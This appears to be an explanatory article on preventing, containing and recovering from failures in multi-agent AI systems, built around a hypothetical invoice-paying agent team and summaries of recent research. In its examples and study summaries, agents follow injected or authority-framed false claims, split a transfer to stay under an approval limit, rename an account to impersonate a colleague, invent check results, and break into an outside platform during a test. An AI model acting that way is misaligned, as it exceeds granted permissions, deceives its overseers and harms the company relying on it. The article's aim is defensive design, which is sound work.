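# Preventing, containing and recovering from failures in multi-agent AI systems

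## What multi-agent systems are and what counts as a failure in them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share work, messages, memory or tools. Developers build such systems to write software, answer research questions and handle office work. Because one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake or misconduct can surface elsewhere, sometimes hours later and in a form that is hard to trace to its cause. Work on preventing, containing and repairing such failures draws on two older fields, fault-tolerant computing and computer security, and on recent research on language models.

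An agent here is a language model and its surrounding software, which together choose and carry out actions over several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) calls this software the harness. The model only produces text. When that text requests a tool, such as a database search, a web browser or a bank's payment interface, the harness runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. The harness also keeps the agent's state between steps. Agents affect one another through messages and through shared memory, a store that several of them read and write. Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and hands out the parts. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, actions, results and changes of state.

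Suppose a company uses a team of five agents to pay its invoices, 50 an hour. A planner acts as the orchestrator. An invoice reader extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each document, a supplier-records agent keeps the shared memory of names and bank accounts, a payment agent sends the money, and a report writer tells the accounts department what happened. At 09:00 the records agent stores the wrong bank account for a supplier that sends 5 invoices an hour. By the time the alarm comes at 11:00, the agents have used the record for ten invoices. The payment agent has paid six of them, and four are in the queue.

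Developers arrange agents in a few common ways. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a hub, a central orchestrator directs the workers. Magentic-One, for instance, has four workers, which handle web pages, files, code and the command line. In an open discussion, the agents read and criticise one another's answers until they agree or reach a limit. The invoice team mixes the first two, because it is set up as a hub but invoices pass from one agent to the next as in a chain.

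The way agents are arranged affects how they fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities for market questions. In one chain, the later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, yet the chain still produced a confident estimate. In a group whose members criticised one another, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Another group drifted to the midpoint between its members' estimates. These single cases illustrate the weaknesses but do not show how common they are.

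### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computers settled the basic terms long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the cause was.

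In the invoice team, the error is the wrong account number in the supplier records, and the first failure is the first payment to that account. The fault is whatever led the records agent to store the wrong number. At 11:00 nobody knows what that was. The agent may have misread a digit, or somebody may have sent a forged letter from the supplier.

An error can exist for some time before it does any damage. Suppose the supplier's invoices arrive every twelve minutes from 09:12, and each waits equally long between the account lookup and the payment. If the sixth invoice (10:12) has been paid by 11:00 and the seventh (10:24) has not, the wait is more than 36 minutes and at most 48. The first wrong payment therefore went out between 09:48 and 10:00, and the system held an error for at least 48 minutes before it failed. If a clerk had corrected the record before 09:12, there would have been no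 failure. After 09:12, correcting the record alone was not enough, because invoices in the queue already carried the wrong number. Avizienis and colleagues call an error that is present but undetected a latent error.

They also describe how failures pass between components. An error inside component A spreads until it makes A's service to component B incorrect. This failure of A is an external fault for B. The payment agent looked up the account, found one and paid into it, as its instructions required, so an audit of that agent alone would find nothing wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous AI systems need human judgment, adds that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checks on each component cannot replace a check on the whole.

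Whether an event counts as a failure depends on what the system's owners wanted from it, and their written specification may be silent on the point. For Avizienis and colleagues, a service that follows its specification to the letter still fails if the specification described the system's function badly. People may discover this only from the consequences. Wang and colleagues propose to write a task down as

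S = (G, I, A, B),

where G is the outcome, I the set of conditions that must hold, A the set of authorised actions and B the budget of resources. For the invoice team, G could be that the supplier of every due invoice has its money. I would contain at least two conditions: no invoice leads to two payments, and each payment goes to the supplier's true account. A run that reaches G but breaks a condition in I has completed the task and is a failure nonetheless. A run that stops and asks a human may miss G and still end safely, provided that the specification allows for it.

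### What language models change

The standard remedies for faults in dependable computing are to resend a lost request, check that stored data are undamaged, or return to a saved state. Wang and colleagues argue that each remedy raises a new difficulty when applied to language-model agents.

When a conventional program gets no answer to a payment request, it resends the same request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for the tools that agents call, computes the key from chosen fields of the request. If the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the stored result of the first call and does nothing further. But an agent's model writes the request afresh, and the second version may differ from the first. If the payment agent gives the reference as "Invoice 2041,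 March" the first time and "INV-2041" the second, and the reference is one of the chosen fields, the keys differ and the supplier is paid twice. A safer key would use only fields that the model does not write, such as the invoice's number in the company's ledger.

Agents have good reason to be careful here, because a missing reply doesn't mean the action failed. The bank may have made the transfer and its reply may have got lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicated actions, gave some of its agents this warning and advised them to look for traces of the first attempt before trying again. According to Wang and colleagues, frontier models in the study duplicated an action that was still in progress, or whose request arrived twice, in 56–74% of episodes. Attaching a key to every such action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But this works only if the outside service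 honours the key, and only one of the four platforms in the study's social media posting tool did.

An agent can also duplicate an action when no reply has been lost. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business software, includes a run in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out a $15.50 checkout correctly and awarded the customer 155 loyalty points. The simulated user then pressed for timestamps and identifiers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the entire checkout again, leaving the customer with 310 points. The automatic checks on the actions, their arguments, their order and the agent's answer all passed, and only a comparison of the final balance with the required one exposed the failure. This is one run, which the benchmark presents as an illustration, but it shows that checks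 on individual steps can pass even when the outcome is wrong.

Stored text raises a different problem, because it can be intact and still false. An integrity check, such as a checksum, shows whether data have changed since they were saved. The wrong account number would pass, because it is exactly what the records agent wrote. Whether it is correct depends on where it came from and what it means. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". The file is undamaged, but the next agent acts on a claim that nobody made. Databases could hold false entries before there were agents, but agents constantly rewrite one another's notes in free text, and each rewrite can change the meaning.

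Finally, restoring a saved state undoes only changes inside the system. The company could restore the supplier records as they stood at 08:59 and recover the right account number, but the six payments would still be gone. Restoring could also make matters worse, because in current frameworks a restored agent may repeat actions it had already carried out, including payments, and the frameworks often keep no record of which external effects had already occurred. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers of distributed databases knew the basic problem long ago. The newest of these three difficulties is that a request can change when an agent repeats it, while the other two are old problems that agents make more common.

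### Where faults come from

It is hard to tell the source of a failure from its symptoms. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, matches several kinds of failure to their symptoms. Hostile instructions from a user, hostile instructions hidden in a document, poisoned memory and hallucination (when a model confidently makes something up) can all make an agent stray from its task, but each needs a different defence. The table sorts faults by source and applies each to the invoice team.

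| Source of the fault | Example in the invoice team | What a defence has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or silence | The payment agent stops answering just after it has sent a transfer | Notice the silence within a set time, and find out whether the transfer went through before anyone repeats it |
| Wrong content | The records agent misreads a digit of an account number | Compare the content with a source that does not share the mistake |
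| Bad handoff | The invoice reader passes on an amount without its currency | Check, where the message changes hands, that it is complete and means the same to both agents |
| Corruption by outside input | A forged invoice contains text that tells the agents to change an account | Deny text from outside any authority over actions |
| An agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions | The payment agent splits a transfer to stay under an approval limit | Enforce limits in software that the agent cannot alter, and treat its own reports as unproven |

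Silence is the easiest of these failures to tolerate. Avizienis and colleagues describe systems that engineers design to halt when they fail, since a stopped component spreads no false information. Plausible wrong content is much harder to notice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a believable wrong value in only 59%. Wrong content can also differ from one receiver to another, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. If the records agent gave the payment agent the wrong account and the report writer the right one, the money would go to the wrong account, but the report that the accounts department read would show the right one. To catch this, someone has to compare what the receivers got.

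Bad handoffs can occur even when each agent does its own part well. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, a manager agent garbled its group's task or replaced it with another, so the agents worked on the wrong question. In a separate experiment that they cite, researchers corrupted messages between agents across 29,000 runs, and 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. *Maat* (2026), a system of fixed rules for multi-agent work, checks at each handoff that required fields are present and that names and figures agree on both sides. These checks would stop an amount without a currency, but not a wrong account number that every agent repeated faithfully.

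Outside input usually corrupts an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that somebody has placed in a web page, an email or a document. In the scheme of Avizienis and colleagues, an outside attack succeeds only if it exploits a vulnerability, a fault already present in the system. Agents are vulnerable because the model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Attacks also spread between agents through shared material. Wang and colleagues report a test in which hostile content in shared documents reached 60–80% of the agents over up to eight handoffs.

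The last row of the table does not fit exactly into the 2004 taxonomy, which attributes deliberate faults only to humans. The closest fault it lists is an operator breaking a procedure to get past an unforeseen situation without realising what damage may follow. Wang and colleagues retell a similar case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then waited for 81 turns. Nobody had authorised it to rename accounts, but confusion explains its behaviour better than intent does. Other cases are more serious. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber test.

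An agent's motive is hard to establish from its trajectory, but a defender doesn't need to establish it before acting. An agent that pursues something outside its instructions may work around a check, whereas one that has only misread a digit will not. Controls that stop the first kind of agent also stop confusion like that in the Alex Turner case, but controls that stop confusion may not stop an agent that works around them.

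### The MAST taxonomy and its failure rates

The most widely used catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and their colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six human experts developed its categories by reading 150 traces, or logs of runs, from five software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then tried the categories on two more frameworks and used OpenAI's o1 model to label 1,642 traces from all seven. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that this automatic labelling was 94% accurate when measured against human experts.

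The result is 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below are out of all failures identified in the labelling, and the figures for single modes are as reported by Meiklejohn.

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
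| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), straying from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

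*Maat* leaves out percentages for single modes because they changed between revisions of the MAST paper, so figures from different versions should not be compared. Many of the common modes could also occur in an agent working alone, which can repeat steps, fail to stop when it should or act against its own reasoning. Withheld information and ignored input, which clearly require a second agent, together make up less than 3%. Many failures in multi-agent systems therefore seem to be ordinary failures of one agent whose output other agents then use. Meiklejohn nevertheless considers the middle group the hardest to fix. He argues that better-written instructions help with faults of system design, but that the structure has to change when agents misjudge what information other agents need.

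Cemri and Pan also report that whole runs failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time across six systems, which ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The systems were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them, and benchmark tasks are not a representative sample of the work that companies give to agents. The rates also apply to the models of early 2025, which their developers have since replaced several times.

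Later work has reused the categories without updating that range. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to systems on the newer open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but these systems learn their own arrangement of agents, so they are a different kind of system. In 2026, Wang and colleagues assigned MAST labels to runs from collections that others had released earlier. Anyone who needs a failure rate for a late-2026 system will have to measure it on that system.

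MAST's categories have gaps. Cemri and Pan studied agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for separate owners and keep their state private. Three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) do not arise among these agents, but new ones do, such as failing to discover a useful ability in another party's agent. Wang and colleagues note that no MAST mode concerns recovery from external effects, a gap that matters more for the invoice team. An investigator could correctly classify the 09:00 mistake as missing verification, but the taxonomy does not cover the six payments or how to recover the money.

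## Map where a fault can start and how far it can spread

At 11:00 the company knows that ten invoices carry the wrong account number and that the payment agent has paid six of them. It doesn't yet know what else has used the supplier records. It could look this up on a map of the system, which it can draw before anything goes wrong.

### Drawing the map

The map is a diagram in which points represent agents, shared stores and outside systems. An arrow from A to B means that B can use what A produces, or that A can change B. To find the arrows, the company lists, for each agent, the messages it sends and receives, the shared stores it reads and writes, the credentials it holds and the external effects it can cause. For the invoice team, the list might look like this:

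| Agent | Takes in | Writes or sends | Credentials | External effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Invoice data, cash forecast | Tasks for the other agents, payment schedule | None outside the system | None directly |
| Invoice reader | Documents from the mailbox | Supplier, amount and due date of each invoice | Mailbox, read only | None directly |
| Records agent | Suppliers' letters, invoice data | Supplier records | Write access to the records | None directly |
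| Payment agent | Payment schedule, invoice data, supplier records | Payment log | The company's bank account | Transfers |
| Report writer | Payment log, invoice data | Hourly cash forecast, reports | Company email | Emails |

An agent can do anything its credentials permit, including things its instructions don't cover. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" held an administrator's login. The invoice map therefore has an arrow from the report writer to everyone the company's email can reach, not just to the accounts department.

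The harness is easy to leave off the map. Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs that included 58 by Magentic-One. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a call by the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A map of only the agents would have no starting point for this fault. The researchers also sort the state of an agent system into six domains, which can serve as a checklist: the model and its hardware, the agents' goals and knowledge, the interfaces to tools, the outside environment, the state that agents share to coordinate, and human approvals.

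Once the map is complete, the company can use it to find how far a fault at any point could spread. It follows the arrows from that point, then the arrows from each point it reaches, and marks every point along the way until it finds no new ones. At most, the fault could affect all the marked points.

One path runs from the supplier records to the payment agent and then to the bank. Another starts at the payment log, which lists the six payments as settled invoices even though the real supplier has received nothing. The report writer therefore leaves those invoices out when it forecasts what the company still owes. As a result, the forecast shows too much spare cash, and the planner uses it to decide which invoices from other suppliers the company can afford to pay early. The forecast the planner receives doesn't contain the account number, so a search for that number would miss this path.

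Suppose the report writer issues a forecast every hour, and the company holds back the one due at 11:00. Only one wrong payment had gone out by 10:00, so the 10:00 forecast omitted one debt. Over the next hour the planner used that forecast to schedule 50 invoices, 5 from the affected supplier and 45 from others. The trace marks those 45 and the ten with the wrong account number, 55 in all, whereas a search for the number would find only the ten. Most of the 45 were probably scheduled as they would have been anyway, because the forecast was off by only one invoice. To find the ones that changed, someone has to rerun the schedule with a corrected forecast. If nobody had noticed the fault by 11:00, the next forecast would have omitted six debts.

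The company should repeat the trace from every agent, because a fault can spread further than expected. The report writer cannot access the bank account, but it sends its forecast to the planner, which gives tasks to all the agents, so a fault in the report writer can still reach the payments. In a running system, a provenance record can narrow the trace to the data that agents actually used.

### Where faults began in 95 failed runs

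A map shows where a fault could go, but not where faults usually start. The most detailed evidence on that comes from the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced from the first fault to the final failure. Of these, 29 were runs of Magentic-One, and 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. The other seven came from the MAST collection. For each run the researchers filled in what they call an episode record:

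E = (O, I_E, L, D, C, M, σ, U).

O is the origin of the fault, and I_E is the set of required conditions that it affects. L holds the links along which the error spread, D the detections, C the responses and M the visible consequences. σ is the scale of the evaluation, and U is the remaining uncertainty. In the invoice case, O is the records agent's 09:00 entry, and I_E contains the rule that each payment goes to the supplier's true account. L contains the links from the record to the ten invoices and, through the payment log, to the cash forecast. D is the alarm at 11:00, C is still empty, M is the six payments, and U includes whether the agent misread a digit or accepted a forged letter.

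The researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to annotate the runs. A separate instance handled each run, with a protocol of about four pages and one finished example, and read the whole log before filling in 38 fields. The researchers had revised the protocol after a trial on 20 runs revealed 14 points where its vocabulary did not fit the logs. They have no measure of how far human annotators would agree with these records, but they could compare 88 of them with labels by people who had marked the decisive mistake in each run. The model placed the origin at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin is not necessarily an error, because people marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, while the model looked for the first wrong state that led to the failure.

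Faults began early. In the 88 runs with human labels, the median fault began 18% of the way through the run, which is step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the fault's origin and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in what an agent knew or planned. In 40 runs, agents had adequate information but decided wrongly, and in 25 they made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check they had never done. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and somebody then acted on it.

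In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Detection did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response removed the wrong state completely, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator often noticed that the team was looping and told it to try something else. But the false belief behind the loop stayed in place, so the team soon began to loop again in a different way.

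The annotator also judged which controls could have observed the fault and reached the state it affected. A run could have several such controls, but the annotator could label only one as the most direct.

| Control | Could have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the worker did not use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
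| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy that blocks actions at run time | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of untrusted data from control | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

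Provenance was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected many of the invented claims. Checkpoints come last because they don't detect anything. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough once somebody had found where the fault started.

These counts are an annotator's judgments from logs, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The annotator also knew that the runs had failed, which makes evidence against a belief easier to spot. A judge that intervened at every contradiction might also stop many runs that would have succeeded, but the study contains no successful runs with which to measure this. The ranking may not carry over to the invoice team, because the tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no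 action touched a shared or third-party system. Blocking an action before it happens is likely to matter more to a team that holds a bank credential.

### Why agents pass errors on

Agents tend to believe what other agents tell them. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), agents found a bug when they saw the code alone, but accepted the code and moved on to the next task when someone added a comment that the bug had been corrected. The same trick worked on all six systems in the study. Those systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so newer models may be harder to fool this way.

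The wording of a claim still mattered in a later experiment. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, inserted one false claim into the messages of six agent frameworks and checked whether the final result relied on it. The final result rarely relied on the claim when it was stated plainly, although in one setting it did in 46.7% of runs. When they framed the claim with a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", it corrupted 85–100% of final results in five of the frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. The forged letter to the invoice team would probably use similar phrases.

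A message can also lose information and still look complete. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 29,000 runs, deliberately disturbing the communication between agents in most of them and leaving the rest intact for comparison. In one disturbed run, a message reached the verifier without three of its evidence fields. The verifier could read the rest and accepted it. Among failed runs with such partial messages and full detection records, 76.2% gave no immediate signal of failure. When a message in the last handoff of evidence did not arrive at all, every failure gave a signal.

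Agents can do similar damage when they summarise, as in the earlier example where "not checked" became "verified". Wang and colleagues argue that stored facts should keep their source, time and uncertainty through every summary. They propose this as a design requirement and did not measure how often summaries leave out uncertainty.

Shared memory then keeps the false claim in use. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, agents retained a wrong state and reused it. Wang and colleagues use a small model to show why this matters. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 probability of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 0.05 probability of failing for good. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if agents never remove errors, compared with about six in ten if they remove an error with probability 0.25 at each step. The probabilities are invented, so the model only illustrates how much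 removing errors can improve survival.

Delay makes a false claim harder to correct, because other work comes to depend on it. Xie and colleagues counted how many rounds of contaminated text had built up before a correction at different points in a workflow. The average was 1.0 round for corrections at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count measures how much text needs cleaning up, which would grow with time in almost any workflow. It does not measure whether the late corrections failed.

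### How the arrangement of agents changes the spread

Xie and colleagues also tested how a false claim spreads through different arrangements of agents. They put an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the first agent to receive work. In chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In hubs, it spread to all the workers once the central agent had adopted it, and in open discussions it reached almost all agents within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the claim, even where some agents were reviewers. But agents give their standing instructions more weight than a message from another agent, so these results are close to a worst case.

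To describe the spread, the researchers used a model of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim at round t. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))].

In this equation, a_ij is 1 if agent j's output enters agent i's input and 0 otherwise, β is the probability that one exposure convinces an agent, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one neighbour convinces agent i. In the open discussions, the best fit for β was 0.37, so an agent that hears the claim from three peers who all rely on it adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. Each message is less persuasive there than in a hub, where the fitted β was 0.67, but three messages in an open discussion are more likely to convince an agent than one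 in a hub.

While few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts growth if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table of connections, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it measures how strongly the connections feed back on one another. A loop, such as the one through the cash forecast, makes ρ(A) at least 1. In a strictly one-way chain ρ(A) is zero, so the test never predicts growth, even though the claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. For a company with a map like the invoice team's, the forward trace is safer because it also covers chains.

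Where a fault starts can matter more than the shape of the system. In two hub frameworks, a false claim that started in the central agent reached every agent. When it started in a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the claim had to get past the central agent first. Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in two systems where they corrupted either the agent that assigned tasks or the agent that carried them out. Scores on programming problems were lower when the assigning agent was corrupted (25.3 against 29.3 in one system, 22.0 against 26.8 in the other).

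In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its role so that it made hidden mistakes or by altering its messages. The average score fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in groups where all agents talk to one another and 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the exact size is uncertain, but hierarchies did best with both models and both methods of introducing faults. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question and can pick out the one that differs.

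Zhou and colleagues found almost the reverse. They tested three arrangements on 100 tasks with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two from the Qwen family). Under communication faults, the "flat" arrangement completed 53.0% of runs, the sequential one 3.3%, and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

Much of this conflict comes from using the same labels for different structures. In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, several agents worked on the same question below a judge or critic. The hierarchy that Zhou and colleagues tested had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had nothing to compare the worker's evidence with. Their flat arrangement was the sequential chain with one extra connection, not a discussion among equals. That connection carried an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision.

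That extra connection explains nearly all of the advantage. When the message with the worker's evidence failed to arrive, the flat arrangement succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one. When the fault occurred before the worker's evidence entered the extra connection, the difference was at most 0.7 points. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the last handoff of evidence, where the extra connection helps, so the overall figure of 53.0% partly reflects the choice of faults. Switching to the flat arrangement still helped much more than switching models, rescuing 19.3–27.0% of failures on a common set of faulty runs, compared with 0.2–4.5%.

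A chain can also survive the loss of a message if an agent can get the same information later. In 110 runs on administrative web tasks, all without the extra connection, the researchers dropped a tool result. In 82 of the runs, the agents later received another table of results, and 74 of those runs succeeded. In the other 28, the agents received no further table, and all 28 runs failed.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) favours a central agent, provided that it checks the other agents' work. The orchestrators it tested compared reasoning steps before combining the results, and could find and correct contradictions. Agents that worked independently did not correct errors and amplified them by 4.6%. A hybrid design with more communication raised coordination overhead from 285% to 515%, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the centralised design.

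*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that work on separate parts of a task, each with probability p of making an error, where one uncaught error spoils the result. Without such a check, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times the rate for one agent. With five agents and p = 2%, the failure rate is 9.6%. If a hub catches three in four errors, each agent's chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.5% and the task's failure rate to 2.5%. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent and leaves out errors by the hub, which in the tests by Xie and colleagues were the ones that spread to all the agents.

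The same paper quotes measured amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. Under the paper's formula, a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. It also cannot measure the same thing as an amplification of 4.6%. Until someone reconciles the definitions, a company should not use either number to estimate its risk.

The findings still differ after the labels are sorted out. Checking corrected errors in the centralised designs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, while reviewers in the frameworks of Xie and colleagues often passed errors on. This may be because the false claim given to those reviewers came with the authority of standing instructions, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of fault in the same system.

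For the invoice team, a second path to the payment agent would help only if it did not rely on the supplier records. A checking agent that looked up the account number there would find the same wrong number and approve the payment. It would need a source the records agent had not written, such as bank details an employee had confirmed with the supplier by telephone.

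## Set limits before the agents start

A fault can spread along any arrow on the company's map, and the company can remove some arrows before the agents run, most simply by using fewer agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four multi-agent arrangements across 260 configurations, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team under a central orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent. Adding agents also tended to lower scores where a single agent already solved more than 45% of the tasks.

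*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. An agent writes its messages from its context, so they cannot contain more information about the right answer than that context does. An ideal single agent with the full context would therefore do at least as well as a team that works from the messages. Real models can lose details in a long context, so a team may sometimes do better.

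Each invoice goes through the same steps in order, so fewer than five agents would be better if accuracy were the only concern. Security is a reason to keep at least two, because a single agent would both read text from strangers and have the power to pay. The payment agent could also be an ordinary program, since looking up an account and sending an amount takes no judgment. Suppose the company keeps all five agents anyway.

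### Write the task contract

Wang and colleagues describe a task by its goal, conditions, authorised actions and budget. The company must also decide how it will test the result and when the agents must stop. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, include both in a formal contract for agents. For the invoice team, a contract for one working day could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
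| Goal | Every due invoice has led to one payment to the supplier's true account, or is on a list of held invoices with a reason |
| Acceptance test | A program matches each payment on the bank statement to one invoice and to an account that a clerk has confirmed |
| Permitted actions | Read the mailbox, update supplier records, send transfers of up to $5,000, email the accounts department |
| Budget | 400 payments and 4,000 model calls |
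| Stopping rule | Stop at 17:00, when any budget runs out, or after three failed attempts at the same invoice |

The acceptance test uses the bank statement because the agents cannot write to it. Their own payment log listed the six wrong payments as settled. Under the goal, a held invoice counts as an acceptable result. The contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) similarly accept a justified refusal to decide, or a referral to a human, as a valid outcome.

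Ye and Tan describe a research system with no stopping rule in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025 and ran up a bill of $47,000. At an even rate of spending, that was about $178 an hour, so a $500 limit would have stopped them within three hours.

Ye and Tan also tested limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With a budget of 50,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and at most three rounds, the agents used 3,461 tokens on average. With no token budget and up to six rounds, they used 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems under the tighter limits and 60.0% under the looser ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of seven percentage points.

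The harness has to enforce the limits, because an agent can ignore or lose a limit that appears only in its instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused files. In 38, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the harness shortened a long session. The harness cannot enforce a token budget exactly, however, because the number of tokens a call used is available only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A company should therefore set its limits well below the largest loss it can accept.

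### Narrow permissions at each handoff

The contract covers the whole team, but each agent needs only part of what it permits. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, a system built mainly for containment, use this rule when a parent agent hands work to a child:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(agent) ∩ Scope(parent).

Grant(agent) is everything the administrator allows the receiving agent to do in any task, and Scope(parent) is everything the parent may do in the current one. The child receives at most the overlap. Suppose the planner asks the payment agent to pay the invoices due today:

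| | Payment agent's grant | Planner's scope today | Most the payment agent can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a transfer | Up to $20,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| Recipients | All suppliers on record | Suppliers with invoices due today | Suppliers with invoices due today |
| Supplier records | Read | Read and write | Read |
| Payment log | Write | Read and write | Write |

The planner's scope limits the transfers, and the payment agent's own grant prevents that agent from changing the records. The planner needs transfers in its scope to delegate them, but it has no tool for sending money.

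Now suppose that text hidden in an invoice leads the planner to request permission for the payment agent to transfer up to $8,000. The request exceeds the planner's own scope, so it fails before the payment agent starts. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, refuses such a request rather than trimming it to fit. Refusing is useful because somebody can see the refusal in the log. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to where data may be sent. In its example, an orchestrator may send a summary of a confidential contract to the user or to internal systems. The orchestrator can create a formatting agent that may send the text only to the user, but it cannot add an outside web address to that agent's permitted destinations.

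Budgets need another rule because several child agents can draw on the same one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the children's budgets together to stay within what the parent has left. If the planner has $100,000 left and tries to start two $80,000 batches at the same moment, the harness could compare each batch with the full $100,000 and approve both. To prevent this, the harness must deduct one batch's $80,000 before it checks the other.

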